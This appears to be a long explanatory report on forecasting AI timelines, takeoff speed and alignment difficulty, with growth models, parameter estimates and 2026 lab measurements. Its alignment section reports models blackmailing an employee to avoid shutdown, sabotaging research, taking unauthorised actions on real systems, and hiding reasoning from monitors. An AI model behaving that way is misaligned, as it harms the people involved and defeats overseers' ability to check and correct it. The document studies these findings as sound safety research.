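Some disputes about timelines arise only because people summarise the same distribution differently. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and there was a 10% chance of a date more than 25 years away. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of expert-level AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Two people describing this forecast could seem to disagree, with one warning that AI may transform the world within three years and the other replying that it will probably take longer.

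### One wide distribution or several rival models?

Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution over AI timelines. Well-informed people disagree about timelines, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many of those people have broad distributions themselves. Ord suggests that combining the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

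Even a broad distribution implies specific probabilities for the near future. Ord's interval leaves about a 10% chance of transformation by 2029, whereas the AI Futures Project now gives expert-level AI at least a 35% chance before 2028. Ord wrote before METR's assessment of Anthropic and may have changed his estimate since. The two forecasts also use different milestones, but someone who adopts Ord's distribution because it seems modest is still rejecting most of the probability that the AI Futures Project assigns to the next two years.

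If timelines were a matter of statistical uncertainty, Ord's curve could go straight into an expected-value calculation. It has the right form, and so far the revisions have mostly stayed inside distributions like it. But the combined forecast depends on how much weight each of the rival views gets. In this invented example, three models give the chance of automated research by the end of 2028:

| Model | Chance by the end of 2028 | Weights of an optimist about progress | Equal weights | Weights of a sceptic |
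|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds itself up | 90% | 60% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Present trends continue | 50% | 30% | 33.3% | 30% |
| AI lacks the judgement for research | 10% | 10% | 33.3% | 60% |
| **Combined chance** | | **70%** | **50%** | **30%** |

Forecasters choose such weights largely by feel. In the August update, each forecaster decided how much to rely on each of the three methods. Halstead's model gave automated coding a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In 2025, Lifland had likewise set his own median later than the model's, at 2030 rather than December 2028. It's sensible for forecasters to allow for unknown errors, but they can't tell from the data whether to take off ten percentage points or thirty.

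Planners can sometimes use evidence to decide how much weight to give competing models. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and one gives an observation a 4% chance while the other gives it 40%. If the observation occurs, their weights become 9% and 91%. METR's assessment of Anthropic provided this kind of evidence about models of automated research. Few predictions from models of how the whole economy will respond have been tested, so planners can't yet weight those models this way.

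The second reading therefore fits better, and the uncertainty about most of these milestones is scenario uncertainty. A Bayesian can always average the models into a single curve, but that curve is only as trustworthy as the weights given to the models.

### Levels for each milestone and period

| Question | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon in a year | Statistical | The doubling time is steady and holds up under reanalysis |
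| Automated coding by the end of 2027 | Scenario, close to statistical | There are several measurable trends, but the threshold and the curve are in dispute |
| Automated research by 2030 | Scenario | Tests of judgement disagree with one another |
| Expert level at all cognitive tasks by 2030 | Scenario | It depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research |
| Transformation of the economy by 2030 | Scenario, with some recognised ignorance | It also depends on laws, investment and public reaction |
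| Transformation of the economy after 2035 | Mostly recognised ignorance | The technology and the leading companies may be ones that nobody has thought of |

The entry for automated research reflects two conflicting results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Halstead cites preliminary results in which, on tasks with checkable answers, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions. Forecasters' dates depend heavily on which test they think more closely resembles real research.

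For the last row, Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Over another nine years, today's leading AI companies might fail, China might take the lead in chips or invade Taiwan, and mass unemployment might change what voters want from governments. An analyst can write scenarios about any of these, but has little reason to think the list is complete.

A government can still act on the earlier rows. Suppose emergency powers over AI companies are worth having if there is at least a 10% chance of automated research by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz put the chance far above that. Even Ord, whose distribution is much later, puts about a 10% chance on transformation by 2029, and automated research would probably come first. If the powers are worth having only when the chance is above 50%, the government has to decide which model to believe.

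## How uncertain are takeoff speed and the returns to AI research?

Once AI does most AI research, takeoff speed depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become harder to find. Economists model this with an equation, and much of the dispute about takeoff speed is about one number in it, r, which measures the returns to AI research.

### The growth model

In this model, "software" means everything that improves AI except more computing power, such as better algorithms and training data. When the software level S doubles, a company gets twice as much out of the same chips. S grows at a proportional rate of

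c · E^λ · S^(−β)

where E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Suppose first that people do the research and software improves at a steady rate. E^λ must then grow as fast as S^β, so that the two cancel out. Software therefore doubles r = λ/β times for each doubling of effort.

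If AI does the research, a company that doubles its software level S can run twice as many AI researchers on its chips. Research effort E then rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). When r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as software improves. When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

For example, if β = 1 and the first doubling lasts 6 months, each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

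| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 10 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2 years 11 months |

At r = 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on. Their total length never exceeds 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, so the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good in under four years. At r = 0.8, the doubling time grows, reaching 24 months after ten doublings.

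Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is unrealistic for the fast case because λ would have to be 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2 but the runaway takes about 90 months, so r determines whether growth speeds up but not how quickly.

The starting pace matters at least as much. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They assume software had been doubling every three months, so at the median the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days. With that start, ten doublings would take less than eight months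 even at r = 0.8 in the example above, and governments would face a very fast takeoff long before the slowdown helped them.

The median of 8 is a cautious choice from a wide range of estimates. One source was a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly about the total speed-up, they gave answers that implied software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When asked to estimate separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, they gave answers that implied it would be 28 times as fast. As in the earlier tests, the answers depended on how the question was worded, though this sample was very small.

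### Limits on growth

The equation must fail at some point, because software can't improve forever on the same hardware. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by lowering r a little with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away (a factor of ten billion), r falls below 1 after a sixth of those orders of magnitude. Growth would then start to slow once software had improved a little less than fifty-fold.

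Adding researchers also can't always make research faster. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others. Many improvements also don't benefit a company until it trains a new model. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their model of takeoff in August 2026, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

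Another limit is that AI will probably help with some parts of the work more than others. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose building a model involves two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost drops from $2 million to $1.1 million. Making the same process ten times cheaper again saves only another $90,000, because the other process now accounts for nearly all the cost. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI could improve the second process too.

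With limits included in their model, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. For comparison, getting from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT took three years. They treat the model as a rough calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Estimates of r

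The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does this for recent language models. On a logarithmic scale, the work AI can do with a given amount of computing power grew by 0.92 a year and staff numbers at leading laboratories grew by 0.86, so r is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

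In an earlier paper, *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied older kinds of software with longer records. Their best data were on computer chess, for which they estimated r at about 0.83. They warned that dividing growth rates probably overestimates r for chess by a good deal, which is a reason for caution about estimates like Tadepalli's. Their ranges for other fields were very wide. The 90% interval for linear programming, a standard method of planning and scheduling, ran from 0.25 to 3.1.

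In 2025, Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and several more estimates followed. The table uses Tadepalli's comparison of these estimates. The ranges aren't all the same kind of interval, and Eth and Davidson gave no central estimate.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None | 1–4 |
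| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, and a fifth starts at exactly 1. In a takeoff model with a first doubling of 6 months, a λ of 0.6 and no limits, ten doublings take about two years at the top of Tadepalli's range and about 120 years at the bottom.

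Much of the spread comes from how researchers measure software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of how much less computing power a given result needs each year. Three studies put the reduction at factors of 3, 3.5 and 10, and a fourth finds 2.5 for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a factor of 10 implies that r is 2.1, while a factor of 1.5 implies 0.37. Some of these studies cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process, so they partly measure different things.

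Research effort is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill got an r of 1.89 by using the number of published papers on language models. This misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. They also tried using OpenAI's staff and computing power, which gives an r of about 0.96 but misses the academic research that OpenAI learns from.

Davidson and Houlden reach their estimate of 1.2 by adjusting a figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines, which make new easy ideas available. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns may get worse over time.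 Each step is reasonable, but without the doubling, the same adjustments would give about 0.6.

Tadepalli argues that a single r leaves out a second condition. AI has to keep taking over tasks that only people could do before, as well as do more research with each chip. Otherwise, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, however fast the automated ones become. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate that AI is taking over tasks about three times as fast as required, though the range again includes values that are too low. Efficiency per chip is therefore more likely to be the obstacle.

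Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this does not mean a 49% chance of runaway growth, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variation in the results, more than all the other inputs together.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

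These estimates are little help in predicting what happens if AI researchers become plentiful but computing power doesn't. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers might choose experiments so well that they need to run only a few, or most of them might be left waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using about 20% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If they don't change the mix, σ is 0, as with lorries and drivers, where an extra lorry is useless without a driver. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

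If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. In the standard formula, with equal weight on researchers and experiments, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting effort.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Most that unlimited AI researchers could multiply effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
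| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar maximum speed-up of about 30 times for an elasticity (σ) of 0.83. That bottleneck would eventually stop the acceleration, but a thirtyfold speed-up would still be an enormous change. Small differences in σ therefore matter a great deal.

The main attempt to measure σ for AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), gave two incompatible answers. It uses data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. It estimates σ from how the mix of computing power and staff changed as their relative prices changed.

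In their first version, the input is computing power itself and the estimate of σ is 2.58. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as happens when a cheaper input replaces a more expensive one. In this version, runaway growth is possible if r is above 1.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the newest models. Those models grew so quickly that a single experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Runaway growth with fixed computing power would then require ideas to get *easier* to find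 as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

The difference between the two versions reflects structural uncertainty. Their estimates are almost 2.7 apart, with standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18, so more data of the same kind could make both estimates more precise without showing which version is right. Whitfill and Wu say the answer isn't obvious.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used to train finished models. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the assumption could badly distort the second version. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

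Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so at σ = 1, adding AI researchers without adding chips yields only a third of the usual returns. This lowers their figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. Tadepalli leaves out experiments, so the 49% doesn't account for this bottleneck.

More efficient software might ease the bottleneck, because it also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, each software improvement lets them run more. If they have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the newest models, and companies use the efficiency gains to train larger models, the number of experiments stays about the same. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they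 discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small models still work in large ones, although only a few companies could afford to do that at full scale.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research improved considerably in 2026. As described earlier, METR estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the doubling. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74 (2^0.8), close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

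Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

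Anthropic itself reports larger changes. Its October securities filing put the daily code contributed per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

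| Measure | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | More than 45 times the 2024 level | Some of the code may add little |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | About 4 times | People may misjudge what they would have done without AI |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | 26% | Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and a share isn't a speed |
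| Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models | About 2 times the earlier rate | AI's contribution is partly a guess |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | Steady growth | Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without AI |

Anthropic's staff survey has known weaknesses. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends that the company reframe the questions, survey more people and offer more detailed answer choices.

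Even if an estimated fourfold speed-up in coding is accurate, it could have little effect on overall progress. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time. Work that used to take ten hours then takes 5/4 + 5 = 6.25 hours, so the researcher is 1.6 times as productive. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of researchers' output, because experiments matter too, so software would improve 1.26 times as fast. They also attribute half of AI progress to software and half to more computing power. Overall progress would then be only 13% faster, which a company could easily miss in a noisy index.

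The same calculation in reverse shows how large METR's estimate is. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and all of the gain comes through software, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast, and researchers must be nearly six times as productive. If software already accounted for almost all progress, researchers would need to be about three times as productive. The nearly sixfold increase is hard to reconcile with a coding speed-up of 4 that many people already think is exaggerated. However, the survey dates from April, and AI improved considerably between then and October.

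Google's two statements may also both be true. In the growth model, ideas get harder to find, so even steady progress requires more and more research effort. If AI supplied the extra effort, it could be a major factor in Google's gains while the index rose at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu also spoke several weeks later, after more models had come out. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a capability index, and releasing models more often doesn't by itself mean they are improving faster.

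A single invention can speed up AI progress without a feedback loop in which AI does AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Gaining a point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. If r is 1, as they assume, the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI now makes them four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by only about 9%, well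 below the 15% needed.

This doesn't settle the matter, because 9% is an average. If the first eight points brought no speed-up and the last eight brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, and report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding AI grew a hundredfold in six months. The threshold is uncertain too. It would fall to about 8% with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for r, and then even the average gain would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and coding is only part of research.

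### Levels of uncertainty about takeoff

The uncertainty about today's speed-up is mostly statistical. Companies can define the speed-up, measure it again with each new model and check whether the results agree. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide, but a planner can treat it as a rough distribution for Anthropic. Applying it to Google would require further evidence. AI's share of the speed-up is less certain, because estimating it means comparing the real company with a hypothetical one without AI.

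Whether growth will keep accelerating after AI takes over the research is a case of scenario uncertainty. Software progress could speed up until it nears its limits, jump and then stall for lack of experiments, or slow down from the start because r is below 1. An analyst can describe each of these futures, but the odds depend on the choice of model. Davidson and Houlden think progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate at first. Tadepalli's figure of 49% is close, but the agreement means little because they use some of the same kinds of data and treat experiments differently, and Tadepalli's figure isn't a probability.

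Researchers can't tell from a measured speed-up which of these futures is coming. Even if r is 0.5, AI could double the pace of research by taking over many routine tasks, but progress would slow once there were no more tasks to take over. To learn about r, researchers have to see how much extra progress each further increase in effort brings. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power. There are no public figures yet for how much companies spend on running AI systems that do research.

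Our uncertainty about the returns to AI research far beyond human level is close to recognised ignorance. Every estimate of r comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. The usual models also treat better researchers as equivalent to more of them, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If the assumption is wrong, a system much cleverer than any person might find ideas that no number of human-level researchers would, and r could be far higher than past estimates. But r could also be lower if such a system still had to wait for the same experiments.

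Estimates of how far software can improve are similarly uncertain. Davidson and Houlden compare the computing power needed to train an AI researcher with their estimate for a human lifetime of learning, and guess that AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They think a learning system could be much more efficient than the brain, because people see little data and spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. Their final range for the possible improvement is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they say involves a fair amount of guesswork. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, and the true limit could still lie outside it.

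## How uncertain is the difficulty of alignment?

A fast takeoff could leave developers with AI systems far more capable than any they had tested. The danger would depend largely on how hard alignment is. Some researchers think today's methods will be enough, while others think alignment is impossible.

### Scenarios and levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided this range into three groups of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, developers already have most of the techniques they need. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more common, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI model does much of the rating according to written principles. In the intermediate scenarios, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort would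 prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, people can't control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, so they must not build one.

The document gave no probabilities for the three scenarios. Anthropic said one of its top priorities was to learn which kind it was in, and warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI existed.

Later in 2023, Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expanded a similar sketch by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah had compared the possible difficulty of alignment to projects such as building a steam engine or solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Martin instead defines each level by what would be enough to align AI that can transform the world.

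| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody sets a reckless goal |
| 2–3 | Careful feedback from people, or from people and AI |
| 4–5 | AI that helps people supervise work they can't judge alone |
| 6 | Tools that detect deception inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI behaves in new situations |
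| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models |
| 10 | Nothing |

From level 4 up, good behaviour is no longer reassuring by itself, because a capable model may have learned to tell its raters what they want to hear. Martin suspects there are big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

The level also depends on the system, and can rise as AI improves. Martin thought that GPT-4 needed about level 2 or 3, which developers had already reached, but that its successor might need level 5.

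A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), illustrates four ways of spreading probability over the levels. The first puts most of the probability on the easy levels and a little on the hardest, a view the paper associates with many AI companies. The second, common among people who want to pause AI development, puts most of it near "impossible". The other two are a broad spread and a curve with separate peaks for easy and very hard. All four are sketches of opinion rather than calculations from data.

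Both schemes describe scenario uncertainty, since they list possible worlds and leave open which one is ours. Which world we are in matters because the same work can help in one and do harm in another. Better human feedback would make AI safer at level 2, but at level 8 it might mainly make a dangerous system more useful and better at looking safe.

### Does good behaviour carry over to stronger systems?

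Optimists and pessimists can agree about how well aligned current models are, but they disagree about how much we can infer from them about future models. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned, but explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) why this doesn't remove the worry about future ones.

Many optimists start from how developers build language models. A model first learns from vast amounts of human writing, which lets it imitate many kinds of people, and later training picks out a helpful one. If this remains true of stronger models, training only has to choose among recognisably human characters. One reader who replied to Hubinger argued that researchers already have evidence about the hard parts of the problem, because today's models are intelligent without being ruthless optimisers. The reader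 thought that changing this would take a lot of training in the wrong direction, probably more than developers will ever do.

A pessimist can answer that developers keep adding a different kind of training, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and that some ways of completing a task are harmful. Researchers can measure how well the model's original character survives this training, but only in models that exist today.

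The pessimists' best argument is that an AI's skills carry over to new situations more reliably than its good intentions do. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly become general but its alignment doesn't keep up. The usual explanation is that mistaken beliefs get corrected because they cause failures, whereas bad goals need not cause any, just as an engineer with bad intentions can still build excellent bridges.

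Developers also can't safely test an untrusted AI system in situations where it could really succeed in going rogue, which Carlsmith (2025) calls "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Instead, they have to watch how it behaves when it has no real chance of success, then predict what it would do if it had one.

Optimists reply that AI has improved step by step, so developers can test each model before building the next and never have to extrapolate far. Developers also may not need an alignment method that works forever. Martin cites the view, held by the alignment researcher Jan Leike and others, that it would be enough to align a system that can take over alignment research.

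But if methods have a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation of models to the next, and the chances are independent, they have only a 60% chance of carrying over ten times in a row. An optimist would expect developers to notice a failure at one step and fix it before the next, as engineers do with most technology. A pessimist thinks developers wouldn't notice the failure that matters, because a system clever enough to deceive its testers would pass the same tests as an honest one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers would see alignment failing while they could still fix it.

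### Experiments on how alignment training generalises

The most detailed recent results are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used tests that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI agent reading a company's emails learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The agent can accept the shutdown or blackmail the employee. In the others, the agent can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

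Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues then trained copies of it on different sets of examples. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read.

| Examples in the training data | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting temptations much like those in the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
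| The same, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned answers | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the last row, which is the most important, the training examples give the dilemma to a user and the model only offers advice in a chat, whereas in the tests the model has the dilemma and can act. The training still carried over to the tests, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and this copy also did best on a broader set of automated checks. Quality mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

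In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the idea that training can only teach a model to pass particular tests, so they justify moving some probability from the pessimistic scenarios to the other two, but not much. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. Deceptive systems of the kind Martin puts at level 6 would also have passed these tests.

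The headline figures also need careful reading. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs, and no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both trained on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

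OpenAI had tried something similar two months earlier, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), and mostly failed. Researchers took three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, trained another on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and gave the third neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

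On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences shrank as the tests became less like the documents. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AI behaved about as well as the one trained on documents about good AI, and on one it behaved better. When the copies acted as agents, their three averages did not differ significantly.

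The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. The good documents did help in one of OpenAI's chat tests, a blackmail scenario. OpenAI also used only one type of document, about AI systems facing a choice, while Anthropic mixed stories with explanations of its principles. The number of tokens probably doesn't explain the whole difference. OpenAI suggests that its 340 million may have been too few, but Anthropic got a clear effect from 14 million tokens of stories. The OpenAI result should move a reader from the optimistic scenarios towards the intermediate ones, because it suggests that success depends on details nobody yet understands.

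A rough calculation shows how little such studies can settle. Suppose a reader starts with a third of the probability on each group of scenarios and thinks that the two results had these chances of occurring:

| Scenario | Chance of a result like Anthropic's | Chance of a result like OpenAI's | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Intermediate | 60% | 50% | 38% |
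| Pessimistic | 50% | 50% | 32% |

The chances are invented, but there is a reason for the pattern. If pessimistic scenarios look much like optimistic ones until AI is very powerful, results on today's models are nearly as likely in either, and however many there are, they won't change a careful reader's estimate of how difficult alignment is by much.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why results vary. The researchers had models read about a specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had read about different specifications. This gives developers a useful tool, but it also shows that the same good examples are compatible with more than one set of values. The result supports the intermediate scenarios,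 in which progress takes real scientific work.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier summary of the company's experience. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, with no rates to compare with those of Kutasov and colleagues. But it comes seven months later, from people who investigate failures in much stronger models and whose employer has a clear interest in the opposite conclusion. It is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt the optimistic scenarios.

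Lindsey also reports that stronger models are becoming harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will know less about each generation than about the one before, roughly as pessimists predicted. Methods for reading a model's internal activity might make up for the loss.

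The most encouraging evidence concerns failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This makes the easier intermediate scenarios more likely, since AI could do much of the work they require. It is weak evidence about the hard ones, where no benchmark shows whether a fix has worked.

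Accidents provide some evidence about how difficult alignment is. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, so these cases are weak evidence about ordinary use. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If existing techniques were nearly sufficient, such incidents should be rare. They are also the kind of visible, correctable failure we would expect in the intermediate scenarios.

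### The spread of expert estimates

Experts' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe vary widely. The table lists medians from the 2022 tournament, the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, and the adversarial collaboration that followed the tournament.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, after the debate | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
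| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Another subset of the same researchers | Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% |
| Concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, after the debate | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |

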